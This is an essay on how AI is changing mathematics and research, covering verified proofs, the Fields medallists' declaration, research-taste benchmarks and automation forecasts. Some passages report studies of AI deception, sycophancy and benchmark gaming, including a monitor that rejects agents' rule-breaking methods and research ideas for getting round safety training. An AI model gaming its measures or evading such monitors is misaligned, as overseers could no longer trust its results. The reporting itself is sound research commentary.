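Finally, mathematicians incorporate the result into the standard theory of its field. They state it in its natural generality, connect it to neighbouring results, teach it to students, and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao calls this canonicalization. He considers it the slowest stage and the most valuable, because many applications become feasible only once mathematicians have fully digested the theory. AI also depends on it, because models learned their mathematics from theories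 that people had refined in this way.

A proof goes through five stages: generation, verification, exposition, acceptance, and absorption into standard theory. A proof checker handles verification, and training a model against the checker helps with generation. Tao proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. By his rule, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a machine has verified it.

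### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

For a long time mathematicians could aim at solving problems and leave their other goals unstated, because a solved problem was a good proxy for progress toward those goals. Solving a hard problem often required a new technique. Other researchers took up the technique and taught it to students, someone wrote the textbook, and the theory turned out to have uses elsewhere.

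Tao expects AI to weaken the proxy, in line with Goodhart's law, for two reasons. Generative AI is designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, so it is good at finding gaps between a measure and what the measure stands for. AI companies also have financial reasons to pursue achievements they can advertise. The first reason matters little for proofs in Lean, since a model can't get one accepted by making it look right. But his account suggests a simpler reason, which is that until recently nobody could prove a hard theorem without learning a great deal on the way, and now a machine can do the part of the work that people learned from.

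Tao expects that if proofs become abundant, backlogs will form at every later stage. AI would produce proofs faster than people can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. The readable proofs would overwhelm volunteer referees, and the published ones would be too numerous to work into standard theory. Journals, prizes and hiring all developed when proofs were scarce.

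On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers at once. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, called the release a watershed. Calegari (2026) writes in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that the papers contain some "tremendous ideas" but are atrociously written, and that a few are wrong. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts complained that OpenAI had spread 372 results over 719 files and failed to credit earlier ideas. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) holds the company to the same standard as human authors, whose ideas don't enter the canon until the authors fix their exposition.

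Researchers in mathematics, physics and computing post papers on arXiv before review, and the server receives tens of thousands a month. Most of them contain no machine-checked proofs, so we can't infer from the total how many correct theorems go unread. A limit on papers per author would be a crude way to reduce the number of submissions, because a paper proving a minor theorem would count as much as one proving a major theorem.

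A larger supply of correct proofs can help a field even if it has no more readers than before. Suppose its mathematicians can absorb 100 results a year, and AI raises the supply of correct proofs from 100 to 1,000. The field gains nothing from the extra 900 if they absorb whichever 100 arrive first, but it may gain a lot if they can easily pick out the best 100. The benefit then depends on how much effort it takes to judge what a proof is worth, and Lean doesn't reduce that effort.

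### The medallists' declaration

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. Tao had been one of the profession's best-known optimists about AI. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

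The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. In their view, a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for mathematicians' main goal of understanding the concepts involved. Famous problems used to serve as landmarks because a solution was a sure sign of new insight. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. Companies often rush to announce their solutions without isolating the new ideas or citing the work they used.

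The declaration also makes a stronger claim, that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". The medallists point out that supervisors often choose problems to develop their students' skills. They also fear that AI's ideas will never be fully developed without mathematicians willing to work on them. On this view, a proof that nobody understands could leave mathematics worse off, rather than just adding less than people hoped.

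David Bessis, a mathematician who left the field to found a machine-learning company, once announced a theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He never wrote out the proof, hoping that a younger mathematician would. Bessis (2026) concludes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that by claiming the result, he had left nobody with an incentive to write it up. An AI company that posts hundreds of solutions could do the same on a larger scale if mathematicians keep giving most of the credit to whoever comes first.

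### Three replies

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he replies that mathematicians have always understood selectively, routinely using theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, ran to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen argues that if mathematicians may build on that, they may also build on machine-verified proofs, which would give them more tools to work with.

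He adds that it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, which could force them to ask what is worth understanding. He also thinks truths can be useful before anyone understands them. Finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge that brought rewards and prestige, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it for us. If famous problems prove easy for machines, he would consider that a discovery about the problems.

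The comparison with satellites fits people who want an answer, as a navigator does, better than it fits people who hoped to learn something by looking for one. The classification of finite simple groups also differs from Alpöge's proof. No one person had absorbed the whole classification, but human authors had written its parts and could explain them.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, was dissatisfied with the declaration for other reasons. He thinks it is naive to complain that companies have commercial goals. He agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities and journals have rewarded results for decades. Departments count papers and citations, and judge young researchers by their publication lists. He writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.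 He thinks 25 Fields medallists wasted a great chance to push for different rewards.

This criticism applies to the declaration more than to Tao, who in August had asked mathematicians to put less weight on being first and more on explaining, refereeing and publishing. Others have since made concrete proposals. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wants universities to credit a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have credited a new proof. Sanderson (2026) suggests in *If math is more than proof* that this would also help outsiders see what mathematicians contribute. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose in *Mathematics of the Future* that hiring rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, instead of treating papers alone as decisive.

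Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stay poor at everything else. Some evidence already supports him. In the second round of First Proof, a project Tao describes, experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for both correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one of the four systems received a passing grade, meaning that its solution was nearly flawless or needed only minor revisions. The models tested were available in May. If AI learns to explain well, the backlog of proofs awaiting readable write-ups could disappear, but people would still have to read the write-ups.

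The third reply came from Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, a Fields medallist who agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but declined to sign the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that mathematicians range from those who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems as a means to that. The declaration could be read as saying that the second attitude is right, and Gowers doesn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament is wrong. He also worries that the profession might become bitterly divided.

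He does accept that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and those in turn by 6 and 6. He found that this process always ends in the constant *n*! for *n*th powers. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but when he later studied such sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

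Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him. His research group in Cambridge had been studying how people prove theorems so that computers could do the same. The group has lost one of its main motivations because language models now prove theorems without insights from that research.

He shows that the medallists' ranking of goals is a matter of temperament, at least for individuals. But his post doesn't refute their other point. Whichever goal a mathematician puts first, a machine's proof doesn't imply that anybody gained the understanding that used to come with a proof.

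### Truth, method and understanding

The two sides often disagree because they have different benefits in mind. A proof can establish that a statement is true, supply a method that people can use on other problems, or explain why the statement is true. A pass in Lean guarantees only that the statement is true. Someone still has to find the method in the code, and a reader may not learn from the code why the statement is true.

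Just knowing that a result is true can be valuable right away. Suppose an AI system finds a faster way to solve the mathematical problem that a widely used encryption method relies on, and Lean confirms the proof. Anyone who protects data with that method needs to know about the attack, whether or not they can follow the proof.

An example like this fits Nguyen's view that verified results can be useful before mathematicians have absorbed them. Lean could confirm that the attack solves the mathematical problem, but cryptographers would still have to work out what that meant for the systems in use. They could start at once, because the systems would already exist and everyone would know why the question mattered.

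Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true added less to mathematics than its fame suggests. Mathematicians had long proved theorems that assume the hypothesis or a more general form of it, and Alpöge's proof makes many of these unconditional. But certainty changes little in practice where people already had a substitute. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that never errs if the general form is true, and by 2002 other mathematicians had found a fast test that needs no such assumption.

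The method could be worth much more, but it is still hard to extract from the proof. Alpöge joked that a written version ran to 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it actually ran to 60,000 and that Alpöge thought most of it would prove unnecessary. Most of the code did turn out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the shorter proof passed all the same kinds of check.

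AI can therefore do some of the work of digestion, at least where a computer can check the outcome. A model can try thousands of ways to shorten a proof, and Lean will reject any that break it. But a short proof isn't necessarily a clear one. Sernau's team also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times the length of the compact one. A developer who rewarded a model for brevity would get something closer to the compact edition.

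Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses in classical terms, but it doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright. A reader can learn the outline of the argument from the guide but still has to rely on Lean for certainty that the proof is correct.

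Explaining why the hypothesis is true will take longer. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that the Lean code is not a proof at all, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and it must give them insight.

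This is mostly a dispute about the word "proof". If we reserve it for arguments that people can follow, what Alpöge released needs another name, but it still establishes that the hypothesis is true. The definition does describe what the medallists find lacking in such results. But it also makes people's failure to follow the argument sound permanent, when mathematicians had been studying it for only days. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

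So far, this case doesn't support the fear that a machine's proof will end interest in its subject. Bessis's theorem lost its chance of a proper write-up, but the Riemann hypothesis had a draft guide within a day, probably because explaining such a famous theorem brings plenty of credit, even to someone who didn't prove it first. It will take years to learn whether the proof's ideas enter standard theory.

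### Problems that were already famous

AI proofs of Erdős problems are at the other extreme. By August, people had submitted dozens of AI-generated proofs to a website that collects the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Tao thinks many are likely to be correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for them. Some submitters said they weren't qualified to do so themselves.

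Experts may leave a proof unread because they expect errors or find the writing tedious, so their neglect is weaker evidence that the proof is worthless than it may seem. A machine-checked version would remove the worry about errors. Still, when Alpöge released 17 million unreadable lines of proof, dozens of people compiled them within a day because they cared about the answer. If a correct solution to an Erdős problem goes unread for months, at least part of the reason is probably that few people want to know the answer.

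The best-known successes of AI in mathematics make a typical correct proof look more valuable than it is. Companies chose the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem because people already considered them important. Generations of mathematicians had connected the Riemann hypothesis to other questions and worked out what would follow from it, so when the proof arrived, mathematicians knew where to use the result and why the method was worth studying.

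Even a list of famous problems covers only part of what mathematicians value. Calegari points out that OpenAI's October papers made very little progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. He adds that even if they had solved all of it, saying that number theory was solved would be as naive as saying that the periodic table solved chemistry. Chemists used the table to ask better questions. If a model wrote its own conjectures and proved them in Lean, mathematicians could be certain of every answer, but they would have no such history to help them choose which ones to read.

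## Whether AI can learn to choose worthwhile problems

People chose the problem in nearly all of AI's successes so far, from the freelance projects to the Riemann hypothesis. Those who expect the gap between passing a check and doing valuable work to close reply that choosing a problem is a skill like any other, and that models will learn it as they learned coding.

One reason to think AI can learn to choose worthwhile problems is that people leave records of what they valued. Scientists cite some papers and ignore others, and companies keep figures on which features customers used. A model can train on these records to predict which of two ideas people will value more, even if nobody can write a test for value.

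Skill at choosing problems may also carry over from checkable tasks. A model proving a theorem has to choose which lemmas to prove first, and a lemma is worth proving only if it helps prove the theorem. Training that rewards the finished proof therefore also rewards choosing useful lemmas. Most problems are steps towards a larger one, so as developers learn to check larger results, their training will reward choosing well among larger problems.

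AI companies also have a commercial reason to teach this skill. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary science depends on conceptual work and that the market will push companies to make AI good at it. But the commenter also argues that training mainly on experimental results and checked proofs would produce this ability only by luck.

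Finally, to replace people, a model only has to choose problems as well as they do, and there is good evidence that people often choose badly.

### How often people's ideas work

That evidence comes from A/B tests, online experiments in which a company shows a new feature to a random half of its users and the old version to the rest. Because only chance decides who gets the feature, any difference in behavior between the two halves that is larger than chance would explain must come from the feature.

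Suppose the makers of the accounting program have 200,000 customers and give half of them the export button. A month later, 80.6% of the customers with the button are still using the program, compared with 80.0% of the others. The standard error of the difference is about 0.18 percentage points, so chance would very rarely produce a gap of 0.6 points. With only 300 customers, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and chance could easily produce the same gap.

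Ron Kohavi led the team that ran such experiments at Microsoft. In *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009), he and his colleagues reported that only about a third of well-designed experiments meant to improve a key measure did so. In *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017), Kohavi and Thomke add that another third made no clear difference and the last third made things worse. At Google and at Microsoft's search engine Bing, only 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results, perhaps because people had already made most of the obvious improvements.

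These features worked well enough to put in front of real users, and somebody had thought each of them worth building. Most still did not improve the measure they were meant to improve. The real figures are similar to those in the earlier made-up example, where 20 of 100 passing results were useful.

People also overlook good ideas. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a small change to how Bing displayed the headlines of advertisements. The change would have taken an engineer a few days, but managers gave it a low priority and it went untested for more than six months. When an engineer tested it, revenue rose by 12%, an increase worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

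A model whose chosen features succeeded 40% of the time would therefore do better than Microsoft's teams did. The experiments also show that a company can sometimes check a feature's worth within weeks of release. If AI makes features cheap to build, a company could build three, test them all and keep the one that works, so it would need less skill at choosing. But each test needs many users, and some of those users get features that make things worse.

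The measure can mislead too. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that made Bing show very poor results to some users. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. A model trained to raise either number would have learned to make the search engine worse.

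### Training on past results

A/B tests are far too slow for training in which a model makes thousands of attempts at each task. But large technology companies run more than 10,000 of these tests a year, and a model could learn from the archived results. A study of AI research suggests that an archive of about that size can be enough for a model to learn from.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues collected pairs of research ideas with the same aim, such as two methods of getting round a model's safety training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which idea had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They then gave it a tool for finding related papers and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the model's original training data ended.

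The trained system was right 77% of the time, while strong models without the training did no better than guessing. On a set of ideas about language processing, the system scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%, which is no better than guessing. On unpublished ideas, where authors hadn't already dropped their failures, the system scored 63.6%.

This is good evidence that models can learn a kind of research judgement from records, and that experts are easy to outperform at it. But both ideas in a pair had the same aim, so the system learned to choose between methods, and its training did not cover whether the aim was worthwhile.

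To teach a model which problems are worth choosing, researchers need a record of which research mattered, and they usually use citations. *AI can learn scientific taste* (Tong et al., 2026) and *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) both measure taste this way. Citations are an imperfect proxy, because a paper can collect them by being early in a fashionable field. They also cover only problems that somebody worked on, so if every researcher in a field overlooked an important question, the model would have no paper on it to learn from.

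### Choosing experiments

Wen's system chose between finished ideas, but a researcher has to decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark supplies the problem and measures the other two abilities.

The test consists of eight AI research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate coding model runs it and reports the results, and the tested model then decides what to do next. The tested model can use a single graphics chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

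The score is a *compute multiplier*. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final results relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. Models are therefore improving much faster at reaching a good result quickly than at reaching a better one.

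A coding model did the programming for both people and models, so the result reflects their choice of experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback. Hong found that models tended to keep their first attempts on Epoch's research tasks, which offered no score to improve.

### Beating researchers at a fixed goal

An experiment at Anthropic gave AI agents more freedom. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, picked ten faults that language models show, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault they chose a small open model and three to five benchmarks that measure the fault. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours:

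1. An agent reads a survey of past research and the other agents' results, and proposes a method of training the fault out of the small model.
2. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for example by training on the benchmarks.
3. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the result and posts it for all five agents to see, and the agent starts again.

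The score is based on how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closes on each benchmark. It multiplies the benchmark results together, so a method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero overall. The program also rejects methods that make the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the researchers had agents improve scores on only one benchmark instead of several, the gains did not carry over in this way, which Goodhart's law would predict.

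For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. No human idea closed more than 68% of that gap, while the agents' best method in the main experiment closed 82%.

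The contest was also uneven because each person submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts per fault, which favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. But a laboratory can give agents hundreds of attempts, because agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

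In 30 further runs, agents had to start with one of the researchers' ideas but could then move on from it. They did about as well as agents that chose their own starting point, so people added little on these tasks by choosing the method.

But people had already chosen which ten faults to work on, which benchmarks stood for each fault and which other abilities to protect. Choosing a measure is also hard. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three similar projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the measures given to agents often missed the spirit of the task. It also reports that researchers who read the agents' long, jargon-filled logs often formed mistaken impressions, so they may not notice when a measure has this problem.

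### Choosing between research proposals

Testing whether models can judge what is worth studying requires a question that no benchmark can settle. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs. Human researchers agreed with the same experts on an estimated 77%.

The expert labels come from ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart, and used that researcher's preference as the label.

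They needed this filtering because, before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The 77% applies to pairs that the researchers found easy to tell apart, so the human standard is much lower on typical proposals.

The labels also contain mistakes. Suppose each pair has a right answer and every researcher finds it independently with the same probability. Agreement of 77% then means each researcher is right about 87% of the time, so even a model with perfect judgement would match the labels on only about 87% of the pairs. If the researchers share a prejudice, they can agree more than 77% of the time and still be wrong.

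With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Some proposals appear in ten pairs, which makes the true uncertainty larger. If all 19 models in the main comparison had guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%. Fable 5's result may still be more than luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and rose by as much when it scored proposals one at a time.

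Fable 5 also did better when the two proposals answered different questions, choosing correctly on 69% of 74 such pairs. This implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, even though they were instructed not to. Hiding the question improved the models' scores by 17 points on those pairs. Developers can probably train models not to do this, which would close part of the gap.

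Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. If judgement carried over easily from checkable tasks, we would expect such models to do better here. But 92 pairs are too few to say much about how the models compare with each other.

The test may have been harder on the models than on the people. A commenter in the forum discussion of *TASTE* pointed out that the experts could revise their scores after talking to a colleague, while each model judged alone. Someone replying for the project agreed that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. People and models might also both judge better with more time. Another commenter calculated that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and noted that the models used little reasoning and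 couldn't search the web.

Even full agreement with experts would be only a proxy for choosing well, because nobody carried out the proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea written by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers had rated the model's ideas higher before anyone carried them out. Afterwards, ratings fell much further for the model's ideas than for the experts' ideas, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many criteria.

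In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the literature of four fields up to 2025 to agents based on six models. They collected more than 90,000 proposals from the agents and measured how closely these matched the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the 2026 papers much less closely than those papers matched each other. The agents were weakest at proposing concrete approaches and better at finding the directions a field would take.

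This mildly supports the view that models can choose problems, since a direction is closer to a problem than an approach is. But a model can predict next year's topics by following fashion, and it would lose points for proposing an important question that everyone else had missed. The low score on approaches isn't conclusive either, because an approach can differ from what people would try and still work. The agents at Anthropic got better results than people when a benchmark judged the outcome.

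### Choosing the goal

When someone else has set a measurable goal, models can already choose methods about as well as experienced researchers, and sometimes better. There is much less evidence that they can choose a worthwhile goal themselves. The closest tests compare models' opinions with people's. Models do poorly on them, but the tests don't establish that the people were right.

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that solving a stated problem and choosing what to study are different kinds of ability. A system such as AlphaEvolve searches for the best object of a type already named in the problem statement. Alan Turing, by contrast, noticed in 1936 that a human clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. Once he had a definition, others could judge it by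 how many theorems followed from it. Gangloff thinks that a machine could judge definitions this way, but that today's systems get stuck on choosing what to judge.

He presents his explanation of why they stall as a conjecture based on what AI has achieved so far. That explanation also sets a very high standard, because few working mathematicians have ever done what Turing did. A model could choose problems as well as most mathematicians do without that ability.

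Some disagreements about goals have no right answer for a model to learn. Baig and colleagues analysed the experts' discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. A model that forecasts well could help settle those. But another 21% arose because the researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A model can adopt any one person's weighting, but better forecasting won't determine which one it should adopt. Similarly, a model might predict how many auditors and how many shopkeepers would use an accounting feature, but the company would still have to decide whom to serve.

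The agents at Anthropic depended on people's goals in a more practical way. If a new kind of fault appears in a future model, there will be no benchmark for it at first, and Chen and colleagues write, "Without benchmarks, AARs [the agents] have nothing to hill-climb against." Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on the history of AI models to predict the next generation's faults from what people knew about the last one. The forecaster could then recommend which faults to measure first. This would apply Wen's approach to the choice of goals, and researchers could check the forecasts against the next generation of models.

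How quickly such training could work depends on how soon people learn which choices were good. Models will therefore probably learn to choose goals in consumer software first, because tests on real users show within weeks whether a choice was good. In AI safety research, finding out may take years. Until then, a model would have to learn from experts who, before talking to each other, agreed only slightly more often than if they had flipped coins.

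## What the gap does to automation forecasts

AI forecasters may predict that models will solve a class of tasks, that employers will automate whole jobs, that AI companies will automate their own research, or that the economy will grow faster. They often cite rising scores on checkable tasks as evidence for all four. But the gap between passing a check and doing valuable work barely affects some of these predictions and could make others come true years later than forecast.

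Predictions about tasks are the safest. A prediction that models will pass the tests on every program in a benchmark by 2028 requires only that they pass those tests. For AI to replace programmers, the code must also do what customers wanted, and the AI must be able to find out what that is. To automate AI research, a company needs models that choose well among experiments it can't afford to run all at once. The economy will grow faster only if people have a use for the extra output and the work AI can't do doesn't delay the rest.

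At OpenAI, models already do many research tasks, but the company hasn't automated research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Success varies a lot even on well-defined tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

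### Constant gaps and growing gaps

Suppose, for illustration, that time horizons double every five months. The old doubling time was about seven months, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in October 2024 at 40%, which shortens the doubling time to five. Suppose also that the horizon on work a demanding client would accept is always a twentieth of the horizon on tasks with automatic checks. Closing a 20-fold gap takes about 4.3 doublings, so work the client would accept lags by about 22 months, whether the tasks take a day or a month.

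The gaps that researchers have measured imply similar delays. METR's horizon is 50 minutes for passing tests and 8 minutes for satisfying maintainers, a gap of about a factor of six that would take 13 months to close. Naam's factors of 33 and 41 would take 25 and 27 months, so a forecaster who ignored a gap of that size would be about two years too early.

The error can be much larger if valuable work also improves more slowly. Going from one-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month's work, takes 7.3 doublings, which is 37 months if the horizon doubles every five months but 73 months if it doubles every ten. Both kinds of work start with the same horizon in this example, so comparing them at the start would show no gap. When the faster one reaches 160 hours, the slower one is at about 13 hours.

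The evidence is mixed on which case is closer to reality. METR's figures on accepted code look more like a constant proportion than a growing one. But Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks that models' taste and judgement improve substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. He suspects that taste comes mainly from pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of data), except in areas where companies train models heavily with rewards. He guesses that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If a horizon that depended on taste doubled every 15 months, it would take about nine years to go from an hour to 160 hours. Greenblatt adds that pretraining might progress unusually fast in 2026.

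Both delays shrink if progress keeps accelerating. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) includes a version of the trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon on checkable tasks would reach 160 hours after 27 months instead of 37. The horizon on the client's work, if it stays 20 times shorter, would reach 160 hours only about eight months later, because by then each doubling would take little more than two months.

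### The time that people still spend

Time horizons don't show how much faster a whole job gets when AI does part of it. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 80 of them on work that a machine can check. If AI makes that work ten times faster, it takes 8 hours. The other 20 hours stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the checkable work took no time, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speedup could never exceed 5 times. If only 2 of the 100 hours were left to people, the limit would be 50 times.

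Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the time becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster, and the limit is 1/(1 − *p*).

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of how quickly *k* can grow. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that real training speeds up much less.

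In the 100-hour project, raising *k* from 10 to 52 would raise the overall speedup only from 3.6 to 4.6. Shifting 10 of the people's 20 hours of work to AI would raise it to 5.3, even with *k* still at 10. Once AI is quick at the checkable work, forecasters learn more from how many hours people still spend than from another benchmark record.

Those hours include checking what the AI did. If someone had to spend 8 hours reviewing its code, the project would take 36 hours, and the speedup would fall from 3.6 to 2.8. So even for the same kind of work, people's share can grow when the AI's output fits poorly, and shrink when people trust the output enough to stop reading it.

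### Why setting the goals may be enough

The best argument that forecasts hold despite the gap is that research could speed up a lot even if people go on choosing which problems are worth working on. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5%, automating the rest could make research up to 20 times as fast.

The argument also puts less weight on good ideas. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic thinks most progress comes from this kind of work, and that AI is now very good at it.

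An Anthropic experiment shows how little people may need to do. The company gave AI agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as the weak model does alone, and 100% meant it did as well as it does after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, with about $18,000 of computing. People chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. However, the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so the high score overstated what the company gained.

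Amdahl's law also assumes that people's work grows in line with the AI's. If a company runs ten times as many projects of the same size, someone has to choose ten times as many projects. But if the projects become ten times as large instead, people don't have to make any more choices than before. As models handle longer tasks, people can set broader goals, which raises the limit on the overall speedup.

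However, setting goals may look like a small part of the work only because carrying them out used to take so long. Anthropic reports that as its engineers merged more code, human review became a bottleneck. Its staff also now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, and the more AI produces, the longer that could take.

Models may take over some of the choosing too. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the models won about 20%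 of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% of the time. Its suggestions would still be useful to a researcher who could tell which ones to take, though *TASTE* found models weaker than people at comparing research proposals.

### Weak links

Economists have studied the same problem for whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that all depend on each other, so a shortage of one limits the total. If *Y₁*, *Y₂* and so on are the outputs of the tasks, total output is

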